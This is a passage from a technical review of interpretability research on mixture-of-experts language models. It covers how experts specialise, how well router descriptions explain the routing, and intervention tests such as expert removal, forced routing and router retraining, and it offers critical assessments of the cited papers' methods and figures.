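The result is strong evidence against one topic per expert. Even if the groups were somewhat narrower than a domain, dividing 50 of them among 32 experts without overlap would give each expert only one or two. It is less clear how far the experts are from a random assignment, because the figure of 16.6 assumes that the groups are equally large. If five groups contained half of all the features and the other 45 shared the rest equally, random choice would give about 13.4. Random sets of 20 features drawn from the real groups would give a better baseline.

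An expert with only one job can also fail this test. Suppose an expert completes the final part of any name. Its features might include the endings of drug, company and place names, which would probably fall into different groups because their descriptions mention different subjects. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts collect tokens with similar content or tokens that need similar processing, but suspect that the second idea may be more useful.

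One randomly chosen expert, from layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, is hard to describe as having a single job. It receives fragments of injury words such as "bruis", punctuation in code and legal citations, the last parts of brand names such as "Leica", and electronic components such as diodes. A route diagram would show the same node for all of these inputs.

### How much of the routing the descriptions explain

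RouterInterp, which Lasy and colleagues built on this analysis, produces a description of when the router selects an expert. For each of the expert's 45 most predictive features, it collects passages where the feature is active and the token goes to the expert, and passages where the feature is active but the token doesn't go to the expert. Claude Sonnet 5 compares the passages and writes a single description. GPT-5.6 Luna then uses the description to judge new passages, 15 that contain tokens sent to the expert and 85 that don't.

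The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the scorer's positive answers that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that it finds):

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Answering "yes" every time | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The features account for only part of the improvement over token lists. When a language model summarised full passages that activated an expert, without sorting them by feature, the score on gpt-oss-20b was 0.42. Sorting by feature added the remaining 0.07. The choice of scorer is probably not a major problem, because in a small check with 150 examples the scorer agreed with human raters about 86% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time.

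Still, a score of 0.49 leaves much of the routing unexplained. In one version of the method, precision averaged 0.47 and recall 0.64. At those rates, the scorer would find about 10 of the 15 true cases and wrongly flag about 11 of the 85 others. Adding features helps less and less. Going from 25 to 45 features made the descriptions about 90 tokens longer but raised the score by only 0.03.

Some of the missing information may come from attention. The autoencoders read the hidden state before the layer's attention, while the router acts after it, so the features can't include what attention adds. The quality of the autoencoders matters too. At layer 16 of gpt-oss-20b, where they rebuild the hidden state least accurately, a classifier that predicted the selected experts from the features had an F1 of only 0.44, compared with 0.56 when it used the largest entries of the hidden state itself.

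Even a perfect score would only mean that the description predicts when the expert runs. Someone could know that an expert always runs on the word "diode" without knowing whether it retrieves a fact about diodes, completes the word or adds almost nothing.

### What an expert receives and what it produces

Herbst and colleagues address this directly by describing experts according to their output. They measure how strongly an expert acts on a token x by the length of the vector it adds:

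$$g_i(x)\, \lVert E_i(x) \rVert_2$$

Here g_i is the routing weight and E_i(x) is the expert's output. For each expert, Herbst and colleagues give a language model the 20 passages with the strongest contributions and the next tokens that the expert's output promotes most. They find these tokens by multiplying the output by the matrix that the model containing the expert uses to turn its final hidden state into next-token scores.

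Many of the resulting labels describe small operations. One expert in the last layer of OLMoE runs inside LaTeX formatting commands and favours closing braces. An expert in another model, ERNIE, runs on "and" in phrases such as "boots and the like" and favours words such as "alike". A list of incoming tokens would miss part of the first label, namely that the expert pushes towards closing the formatting command.

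Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts are fine-grained task experts, rather than specialists in broad subjects or simple processors of particular tokens. To check the labels, they wrote sentences that should activate an expert and lead it to favour a particular word. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the expert should run on the last "the" and favour "room". They tested 30 OLMoE experts with 20 such cases each. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word's score, and often it contributed the most. On sentences written for other experts, the router didn't select the tested expert at all in 80% of cases.

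They also measured separately how specialised an expert's incoming tokens and favoured tokens are. Both measures sort the vocabulary into groups and compare the expert's distribution over those groups with the average for its layer. In the late layers of OLMoE, the favoured tokens became much more specialised. An expert there can receive fairly general text and still have a precise effect.

Herbst and colleagues found higher scores with 5,000 small groups than with 10 large ones, and they take this as evidence that experts specialize in tasks rather than subjects. But merging groups can't increase their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so even an expert devoted entirely to biology would tend to score higher with smaller groups. The increase in late layers doesn't have this problem, since it also appears when the number of groups is fixed.

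These findings may still be compatible with superposed specialisation, because the two teams sampled different parts of an expert's activity. Herbst and colleagues used the passages where an expert acts most strongly, which may all involve just one of its functions. When Lasy and colleagues scored this kind of description on ordinary OLMoE passages, the average F1 was 0.31, and 19% of the descriptions were so narrow that they scored zero. Herbst and colleagues report scores above 0.8 for most experts, but half of their test passages were positive, so answering "yes" every time would score 0.67.

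An expert can also have many functions while each of its neurons has only one. For each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of code, Herbst and colleagues looked for the single neuron that best identified it. They usually found a better neuron in an MoE model than in a comparable ordinary model. Searching every expert gives an MoE model more chances of a good match, but the result is consistent with an expert having one neuron for injuries and another for diodes. The route would show which expert was used, but not which of its neurons responded.

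### Different neurons inside the same expert

Zhou and colleagues looked for this kind of division among neurons. The output of an MoE layer's routed experts is a sum over experts e and their neurons i:

$$y(t) = \sum_{e} p^e(t) \sum_{i} a_i^e(t)\, w_i^e$$

The routing weight p^e(t) is the same for every neuron in an expert. The activation a_i^e(t) belongs to one neuron and varies with the token t, and w_i^e is the vector that the neuron adds to the output. A neuron's importance for a kind of text is the combined size of its contributions over all the tokens:

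$$I_i^e = \left(\sum_t \left[p^e(t)\, a_i^e(t)\right]^2\right)^{1/2} \lVert w_i^e \rVert_2$$

By this measure, samples of the same kind of text share far more of their most important neurons than samples of different kinds do, but the experts that contain these neurons also process other text.

Zhou and colleagues estimated how much of the difference between domains could come from routing alone. They calculated the overlap that would occur if each expert ranked its neurons in the same order for every domain. For example, if an expert had 100 of the most important neurons for medicine and 60 of those for code, all 60 code neurons would be among the 100 medical ones. Under this assumption, the average overlap between domains in Qwen3-30B-A3B would be 29%, but the actual overlap was 16%. The actual overlap was also well below the calculated one in the other five models, so different kinds of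 text use partly different neurons even in experts that they share.

Differences in vocabulary explain only part of this. For tokens that occur in every kind of text, 74–91% of the gap between same-domain and cross-domain overlap remains, so context affects which neurons matter for the same token. However, the token may also have gone to different experts in different contexts. A more direct test would compare which neurons respond to identical tokens that took identical routes.

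The selected neurons are important for the model's performance. When the researchers switched off the top 10% of neurons for code, all six models solved none of the problems on HumanEval, a programming test, where they had previously solved between 37% and 98%. Removing a random 10% lowered scores by at most 16 percentage points across nine tests. But the researchers tested each altered model only on tasks from the matching domain. Other domains also use some of the code neurons, so removing them may have damaged the model well beyond code.

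### Stable experts, changing neurons

A route can also stay the same while training changes what happens along it. Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons and whole experts by importance in saved versions of two models, then measured how well the rankings agreed:

| Rank correlation | OLMoE | OpenMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, neighbouring versions | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Neurons, neighbouring versions | 0.94 | 0.84 |
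| Experts, first and last versions | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Neurons, first and last versions | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The first two rows are medians and the last two are means. Between neighbouring versions, the ranking of experts looks almost fixed, while the neurons inside them change more. Some difference is expected because an expert's importance is the sum over its neurons, so small changes in opposite directions cancel out. Over all of pre-training (the main stage of training on general text), the expert rankings also change a great deal.

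To test whether changes in routing explained the changes in neurons, Zhou and colleagues looked for steps in training where no more than 5% of the routing load moved between experts but the correlation between neuron rankings was below 0.90. They found 240 such cases among 5,808 comparisons in OLMoE. On new text, 209 of the 240 met both conditions again, so most were not accidents of the sample. In these cases, most of the change came from importance moving between neurons in the same expert.

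Routing load is the total number of tokens per expert, so individual tokens could have swapped experts without affecting it. The result makes it likely that some tokens kept their routes while the computation changed, but the researchers didn't follow individual tokens to confirm this. The problem is mostly limited to pre-training and the first stage of fine-tuning. In later stages, the median correlation between versions was above 0.997 for both neurons and experts.

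A description of an expert in one saved version of a network may therefore be wrong for a later version, even if the route diagrams look the same.

### When good predictions reveal the experts

Even if the data came from a set of separate experts, a model can predict the data well without having found those experts. For example, if two experts each have a weight of 0.5 and output 1.0 and 1.2, their weighted sum is 1.1. Experts with the same weights that output 0.9 and 1.3 give the same sum. An MoE layer passes on only the sum, so nothing later in the network could distinguish the two pairs on that input. Only other inputs, where the weights or the selected experts differ, could separate them.

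Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparse Routing Help?*, study a related problem in which each output comes from one of the active experts, chosen with probability equal to its weight, plus random noise. The probability density of the output y for an input x is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{j} \pi_j(x)\, \phi\left(y - h_j(x)\right)$$

where h_j is the function of expert j, π_j its weight and φ a normal distribution. Here the two pairs would be distinguishable in principle, since the second spreads the outputs slightly more widely. With a noise variance of 1, however, the total variances would be 1.01 and 1.04, and it would take a lot of data to tell them apart.

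The analysis makes generous assumptions. The data come from a model of exactly this form, and the researcher knows the number of experts and the amount of noise. Inputs are spread evenly over a fixed range, and the fitting procedure finds the best possible solution. There are also technical conditions on the shapes of the expert functions. Under these assumptions, the error in the predicted distribution shrinks at the rate √(log n / n), where n is the number of examples, however similar the experts are. When all k experts are active on every input, the upper bound on the error in the individual expert functions is instead of order

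$$\Delta^{-(2k-2)} \sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}$$

where Δ is the average difference between the outputs of the two most similar experts. With four experts, halving Δ makes this bound 2⁶ = 64 times larger. Returning to the original bound would take roughly 64², or 4,096, times as much data. Prediction would be just as good throughout.

Experts that form well-separated groups are easier to recover, because the exponent then depends on the size of the largest group. Top-k routing can help in a similar way. If only two experts are active at a time, halving Δ makes the bound 4 times larger, whatever the total number of experts. But this result covers each expert only where it is active, and leaves out regions that inputs rarely reach. The match between fitted and true experts can also change from region to region, so fitted expert 3 might correspond to different true experts for different inputs.

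When only one expert is active per input, the model can recover the selected function even if some experts are identical, because that function is the centre of the predicted distribution. But this doesn't guarantee one consistent set of labels for all the experts.

These are upper bounds, and Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the true dependence on Δ is as severe. The results don't transfer directly to language models, because nobody knows whether text has a true set of experts to recover. But if good prediction doesn't guarantee recovering true experts even when they exist, a language model's accuracy is no evidence that its experts match natural divisions in language. Expert 3's role may be specific to one trained model, and another equally accurate model might have no expert with that role.

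### Routers that are readable by design

One response is to make the routing itself easier to read. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, give each expert a learned vector called an anchor. The router's score for expert i is

$$r_i = \tau \cos(h, a_i) = \tau\, \frac{h \cdot a_i}{\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert a_i \rVert}$$

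where h is the token's vector, a_i is the anchor and τ is a learned number that controls how sharply the router prefers the closest anchors. This resembles the way a Neural Interpreter compares an element's type with each function's signature. A token's route then has a simple explanation, which is that its vector pointed more towards the selected anchors than towards the others.

Ternovtsii and Bilak compared this router with a standard one in small language models with four layers and 256 experts per layer, using three random seeds. The more readable router was about as accurate as the standard one. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 12.57 with anchors and 12.45 with the standard router under one training schedule, and 12.52 and 12.57, respectively, under another.

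The experts were no more coherent with anchors, though. Anchors scored 0.232 on how closely related each expert's tokens are, against 0.250 for the standard router, and 0.362 on how distinct the experts are from one another, against 0.361. Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that specialisation depends mainly on the training procedure, which starts with one expert per token before moving to four and penalises experts that receive too few or too many tokens. Anchors did keep the pieces of a word together better in deeper layers.

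A standard router is less opaque than they suggest when they describe the advantage of anchors as "inherent inspectability". It scores an expert by the dot product of h with a weight vector w_i, which equals ‖h‖ ‖w_i‖ cos(h, w_i). The length of h is the same for every expert, so the ranking depends only on the cosine and the length of w_i. Anyone with access to the weights can calculate both. The anchor design removes the effect of length, so a high score always means a close match in direction.

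The vectors have no preset meaning in either design. Anchors start as random directions or, in one variant, as copies of token vectors, and finding out what a trained anchor represents requires looking at the tokens near it. Despite the name "semantic anchors", 44–54% of the specialisation that Ternovtsii and Bilak found was grammatical.

*A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) gives the router an explicit state to read alongside the hidden state. To check that trained routers use the explicit state, the paper removes its contribution to the scores and keeps everything else fixed. This changed the selected pair of experts in 87.6% of routing decisions in SmolLM2 models and 69.9% in Gemma models, averaged over three seeds, so the routers clearly depend on the explicit state. Removing an equally large part of the hidden state's contribution would show whether they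 depend on the explicit state more than on other information.

Both designs help explain why a token went to an expert. Ternovtsii and Bilak state that theirs doesn't explain the expert's internal computation. Each of their experts is a two-layer feed-forward network that receives the token's whole vector, including whatever attention has just added. A cosine of 0.8 with an anchor for medical words would explain why "bruise" went to that expert. It would not show what vector the expert produced, or whether the model's next word would have been different without that vector.

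## Testing whether a route matters to the output

A route can accompany an output without helping to cause it. Suppose a token in a medical sentence goes to expert 17, and the model then predicts "brain". The token's hidden state led the router to choose expert 17, but that hidden state also passes through the residual connection and might have produced "brain" anyway. Observing more medical sentences wouldn't show whether the route helped cause the prediction, because the hidden state and the route would change together. An intervention changes the route while keeping the hidden state that enters the layer fixed.

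| Intervention | If the output or accuracy changes | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Train with random or equal routing | Learned routes help or hinder the network | The modules adapt to whatever they receive, or routing adds little |
| Scramble the routes after training | The trained modules are not interchangeable | The modules do similar work, or very little |
| Remove a module | The network relies on it | Other modules compensate, or it was not needed |
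| Send an element to different modules | Those modules can alter the output | They resemble the originals, or later layers correct the difference |
| Retrain only the router | The existing modules can do more than their old routes allowed | The modules lack the necessary computation, or training missed a better route |

Any large disturbance can change an output, so a positive result also needs a control, such as forcing the element just as strongly onto a random path.

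The test that Herbst and colleagues call causal attribution calculates how much an expert's output adds directly to a word's final score, so it is not an intervention in this sense. It misses whatever the expert does by influencing later layers, which could be most of its effect for an expert in layer 4 of the 16-layer OLMoE.

### Replacing learned routes with equal ones

Researchers working on capsule networks faced this problem early. These image networks group neurons into capsules, each of which outputs a vector. The vector's length is supposed to represent how likely a particular part or object is to be present, and its direction describes properties such as position and angle. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton introduced CapsNet in 2017. Its routing procedure strengthens the links between capsules whose outputs agree. The links for each picture were supposed to form a parse tree in which, for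 example, wheels and windows join to make a car.

If so, the links should change with the picture. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, measured how much the link strengths from a capsule u to the n capsules above it vary across pictures:

$$\text{dyr}(u) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\text{std}(c_i)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)}}$$

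Here c_i is the strength of the link to capsule i, and the denominator is the standard deviation under ideal routing, which picks one target per picture and uses all n equally often. Multiplying the result by n gives roughly how many targets the capsule's links vary among. In networks with four routing layers, trained on digits, this number was only about 1.7 and 1.8 in the middle two layers, so once a capsule was active, its links there were mostly predetermined.

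Rotating or stretching a digit also changed the trees when it should not have, because the digit's parts stay the same. The stronger the distortion, the more the set of active capsules changed.

Mitterreiter and colleagues then trained networks in which all links had the same fixed strength. On distorted digits, equal links did better in all 21 architectures they list, with 92% accuracy against 88% for the best network with learned routing. They attribute this to capsules that stop responding to any picture during training, which made up 63% of one layer. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, learned routing did better in 19 of the 21 architectures listed and tied in the other two, although they write that equal links won there too. The list contains the architectures that did best with learned routing, so the comparison favours learned routing.

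*Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm* (Paik, Kwak and Kim, 2019) compared five routing procedures with equal links on CIFAR10. Four did 0.2 to 10 percentage points worse than equal links, even with the best number of routing rounds. The fifth did 0.15 points better, well within the variation between runs.

They also switched the routing off after training. A CapsNet trained with learned routing classified 91.1% of photographs of toys correctly, and 91.4% when they made its links equal for the test. In a network trained on digits, they compared the class with the strongest signal before routing with the class that received the strongest links. Both were correct for 95.75% of pictures, and only one was correct for another 1.75%. A drawing of the links would have matched the network's answer very well, even though the routing rarely changed that answer.

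### Random, restricted and scrambled paths

Equal weights are a less natural control for an MoE model, because they would require running every expert. Gu and colleagues instead trained a language model with its routers frozen at random values while its experts still learned. It averaged 45.12% on eight tests, compared with 47.53% for the same design with learned routers. Its perplexity was also higher, at 16.14 instead of 12.91, so learned routing clearly helped the model predict text. The benefit was less consistent across individual tests. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model with random routers scored 61.10% and the one with learned routers scored 56.45%. Without BoolQ, the average gap widens from 2.4 to 3.4 points.

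A random router still tends to send similar hidden states to the same experts, so the experts can specialise in the inputs they receive. The experiment therefore compares a learned way of dividing inputs among experts with an arbitrary one, which retained much of the accuracy. The version with the frozen router also processed text 36% faster, so the accuracy gap might be smaller if both versions trained for the same amount of time.

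Gu and colleagues also tested how many different paths a model needs. They trained a version of PathMoE, their design with shared routers, for 5,000 of its 400,000 steps and found its most common paths. They then continued training with only those paths available:

| Paths allowed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 46.22% |
| 100 | 48.18% |
| 500 | 48.86% |
| All | 48.71% |

The difference between 500 paths and free routing is too small to matter, since the paper reports a standard deviation of about 0.28 points for a similar comparison. PathMoE with free routing used over five million paths, so the experiment shows only that a model can perform about as well with 500, not that it "naturally concentrates on a moderate number of specialized paths", as the paper concludes. Most of the distinctions among those millions of paths seem unnecessary for these tests.

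It is unclear whether the 500 early paths are special. The experts had almost 99% of training left to adapt to them, and might have adapted equally well to 500 random paths.

Scrambling routes after training gives the experts no chance to adapt. Gu and colleagues randomly reassigned the expert numbers in each layer, so that tokens went to the wrong experts. Under full scrambling, perplexity rose by 237% for PathMoE and by what must be 5,328% for the ordinary model. The paper prints the second figure as "5.328%", but it also describes PathMoE as 22.5 times as robust, and 237 × 22.5 is about 5,330. Starting from the perplexities in the paper's main results, these increases would take the ordinary model from 12.91 to about 700 and PathMoE from 12.29 to about 41.

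Trained experts are therefore far from interchangeable, even though a model can learn to work with arbitrary routes. Gu and colleagues suggest that PathMoE is more robust because its experts learn more distributed representations, but the reason may be that its experts are more alike.

The test also doesn't show that the path matters as a sequence, because many separate mismatches could add up to the same damage. A better test would change the expert in one layer, then in another, then in both. If the joint effect differed from the sum of the two separate effects, the combination of experts would matter too.

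### Removing modules

Gondal and colleagues removed randomly chosen functions from a trained digit network and found that accuracy fell gradually. They take this as evidence that the functions are autonomous, meaning each can work without the others. But accuracy would also fall gradually if the functions were redundant, because removing one of five near-copies has little effect.

Comparing the errors could distinguish the two explanations. If the functions do different jobs, removing f₂ should cause mistakes mainly on pictures whose elements had a high weight for f₂, and removing f₄ should cause mistakes on different pictures. If the functions are redundant, removing either one should cause mistakes on much the same difficult pictures.

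Networks trained on visual puzzles with eight function iterations kept at least 70% of their accuracy when their paths were shortened to halve the computation. This is less impressive where accuracy was already low. On puzzles with attribute values outside the training range, the full network scored 19.4%. Keeping 70% of that would be 13.6%, slightly above the 12.5% expected from guessing among the eight possible answers.

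Removing one expert from a language model can greatly change a particular prediction. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* reports a test with the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious". Switching off the expert with the highest weight in one layer lowered the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. However, this was the largest effect of its kind in the experiment, and removing any expert with a high weight might disturb the prediction.

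In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) compared the effect of removing an expert with that of removing a matched control expert. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, across 64 prompts about religion, removing an expert that religion words normally use lowered the probability of those words by 0.26 percentage points more than removing the control did. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.62 points more to 0.04 points less, so the effect may be zero. In a similar test with clock times, the model was already 99.98% certain before the removal, which left little room for a fall.

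Such a null result is weak evidence that the route is irrelevant. Bandarkar and colleagues point out that blocking an expert is a milder intervention than forcing one in, because blocking removes one of many options while forcing takes up one of the few active places.

Removing a whole expert is also a crude test. Zhou and colleagues found that some 13–23% of experts held a disproportionate share of the neurons that were important for only one kind of text, but 17–34% of these neurons were in other experts. Removing one expert therefore leaves part of the relevant computation in place and also damages performance on other kinds of text. Much of the computation along a route evidently has little effect, since the models kept 91–98% of their average performance when Zhou and colleagues removed a quarter of all the expert neurons, chosen for their low importance.

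Removing a neuron can create a path that the network was not using. Suppose neuron A has the value 3, and neuron B outputs 2 − A, or zero if that is negative. If the answer is A + 1.5B, it equals 3 and B contributes nothing. Setting A to zero makes B output 2, and the answer is still 3. Someone looking for the smallest set of neurons that preserves the answer could wrongly conclude that the original answer depended on B.

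*Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) showed that this happens in an ordinary image network without routers. Earlier researchers had identified a picture's critical path by pruning, or removing as many neurons as possible while keeping the output the same. Khakzar and colleagues wrote a pruning procedure that met this goal but sought irrelevant neurons. When it kept 10% of the network, about 69% of the neurons it kept had been inactive on the original picture. With a published pruning method, about 8% of the kept neurons had been inactive.

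They propose selecting neurons by their contribution in the original run, which they estimate as

$$c_j = \left| a_j\, \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial a_j} \right|$$

where a_j is the neuron's activation and Φ is the output. Inactive neurons score zero, so B could not enter the path. When they generated images to excite only the selected neurons, the contribution method recovered the figs in a photograph of figs. Most of the pruned paths produced nothing recognisable from the photograph. Preserving the output is therefore not enough to show that a path is the one the network used.

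### Forcing tokens onto another path

Athmaram and colleagues also forced tokens onto chosen paths. To build a path for religion, they ran words such as "prayer" and "scripture" through the model and noted the most common top-1 expert at each layer. They then added a constant to that expert's router score while the model processed other text:

$$\tilde r_j = \begin{cases} r_j + s & \text{if } j \text{ is the target expert} \\ r_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

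With s = 8, the target expert almost always enters the top eight, and the router chooses the other seven as usual. The control adds the same constant to a random expert in each layer.

In the drawing by Ye and colleagues, colons take visibly different paths depending on how they are used. Athmaram and colleagues forced colons that introduce a type in Python code, and the text that followed, onto the path for colons in clock times. Digits rose from 8.7% to 79.2% of the generated characters, whereas on a random path they made up 1.8%. The experts on the path can therefore change what the model writes. But the output included strings such as "188108824081", so the path seems to promote digits more than the idea of a time.

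Topic paths had a weaker effect. A religion path built from Chinese words raised the probability of English religion words after neutral prompts to 0.83%, about seven times the figure for a random path. Chinese and English words share no tokens, so the effect was not simply repetition of the words used to build the path. A money path raised the probability of money words to 3.6 times the level for a random path, but these were still about 1% of the words the model wrote.

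Athmaram and colleagues suspect that a number already in the text makes another digit more likely. When they forced the path for only the first four tokens, the output was still 60% digits. They did not directly test whether topic words lack this effect.

Of the nine topics, only religion and money responded strongly. Medicine, food, travel and three others showed no reliable effect, and the path for nature promoted religion words and suppressed nature words. A path that tokens on a topic tend to share therefore does not necessarily promote that topic.

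The effect also depends on the expert's weight. A top-ranked expert normally has a weight of about 0.42 in this model, but the added constant raises it to about 0.96. When Athmaram and colleagues set the religion expert's weight to 0.42 in each layer, religion words were still 3.45 times as likely as in normal use. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. Random experts did not raise the probability of religion words at any weight tested, so the choice of expert matters too.

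The effect also varies between models. The religion path raised religion words to 3.2 times the random level in Qwen1.5-MoE and 1.3 times in OLMoE, but lowered them to 0.2 times that level in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

These experiments show what experts can do when forced to run. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, stayed closer to normal use and asked whether the router's own choices are good ones. They took correct solutions to difficult mathematics problems that Qwen3-30B-A3B had written. For each token, they replaced the eight experts in the last layer with 32 alternative sets of eight, drawn with some randomness from the 32 highest-scoring experts. They then compared the probability that each set gave to the next token in the solution:

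| Average probability under the alternatives | Share of tokens | Model's own route | Best route tested | Own route is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 78.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 51.9% |
| 50–90% | 14.3% | 77.9% | 88.9% | 1.5% |
| 50% or less | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% | 0.8% |

For most tokens, then, the choice among plausible routes in this layer hardly matters, but it matters much more for uncertain ones. Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern in three other models and in the first and middle layers of this one, where the largest gaps were 11 to 13 points instead of 20.

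The paper's conclusion that the router is uninformative on uncertain tokens is probably too strong. If the 33 routes were ranked at random, the model's own would come first 3% of the time and in the top ten 30% of the time. In the bottom row of the table, it came first 0.8% of the time but reached the top ten 37% of the time. We would expect this if the alternatives were noisy variations on the model's own route, some better and some worse. The best of the 33 is also easy to identify only after seeing the correct token, so the 20-point gap overstates what a better router could gain.

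Still, standard training gives the router little help in finding better routes. Yoon and colleagues derive how the prediction error C responds to the router's score s_j for expert j:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} g_j\, \nabla_h C \cdot \left(E_j(x) - h\right) & \text{if expert } j \text{ ran} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where g_j is the routing weight, E_j(x) is the expert's output and h is the combined output of the layer. If moving h towards the expert's output would reduce the error, training raises that expert's score. An expert that didn't run has no output to compare, so the error provides no direct information about whether it would have done better.

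### Retraining only the router

Yoon and colleagues retrained only the router in the last layer, which changed less than 0.001% of the model's parameters. On tokens with a high error, they tried alternative routes and trained the router to prefer the best one. They then gave the original and retrained models competition mathematics problems and measured how often at least one of K attempts was correct. The retrained models did slightly better at most values of K, for both Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b.

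The experts must therefore have been able to do slightly more than their old routes allowed. When Yoon and colleagues tested the new router on solutions from the original model, the average probability of the next token, calculated from their results, rose only from about 89.6% to 89.8%. The retraining also used about 2,000 correct solutions, and training the same router on them in the usual way would show whether the gain came from comparing routes or just from more practice on mathematics.

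Gondal and colleagues had used the same idea to test whether a Neural Interpreter learns functions that it can recombine. They built the task from a version of Boolean logic that accepts any number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{and}(x,y) = xy, \qquad \text{not}(x) = 1-x, \qquad \text{or}(x,y) = 1-(1-x)(1-y)$$

For example, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.4 under "and", and 0.9 under "or". The network first learned 20 random formulas, each with five inputs, and produced the answer to each formula from a separate CLS token. It then had to learn ten new formulas, with different parts of the network frozen. R² is the share of the variation in the correct answers that the predictions account for:

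| Trained on the new formulas | R² | Variation left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| New CLS tokens only | 0.920 | 8.0% |
| CLS tokens and routing | 0.986 | 1.4% |
| Everything | 0.995 | 0.5% |

Retraining the routing components (the signatures and the type inference modules) removed about four fifths of the error that remained after training the tokens alone. Gondal and colleagues conclude that the network had learned reusable building blocks and that only the routing between them had to change.

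The comparison lacks a control that trains a similar number of parameters inside the interpreter with the routing frozen. The ten new tokens contain 1,280 trainable parameters, and the type inference modules add roughly 39,000, assuming each has two layers. The control would show whether routing is an especially good place to make changes. If it also reached 0.986, the improvement could come from training more parameters alone.

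"Rewiring" may also be the wrong description. The cut-off in this network was 1.6, so before training almost every element could reach all four functions in a script. Retraining may mostly have changed how strongly each function acted, rather than which functions an element visited. Recording the routes before and after retraining would show whether they changed.

In another experiment, Gondal and colleagues tested whether the functions themselves contained useful knowledge by adapting the digit network to handwritten Japanese characters. They either kept its functions or first replaced the functions' codes and signatures with random values. Accuracy was higher when they kept the functions. But the replacement changed both what the functions did and which elements they received, so either change could explain the lower accuracy. Replacing only the codes in one test and only the signatures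 in another would separate the two effects.
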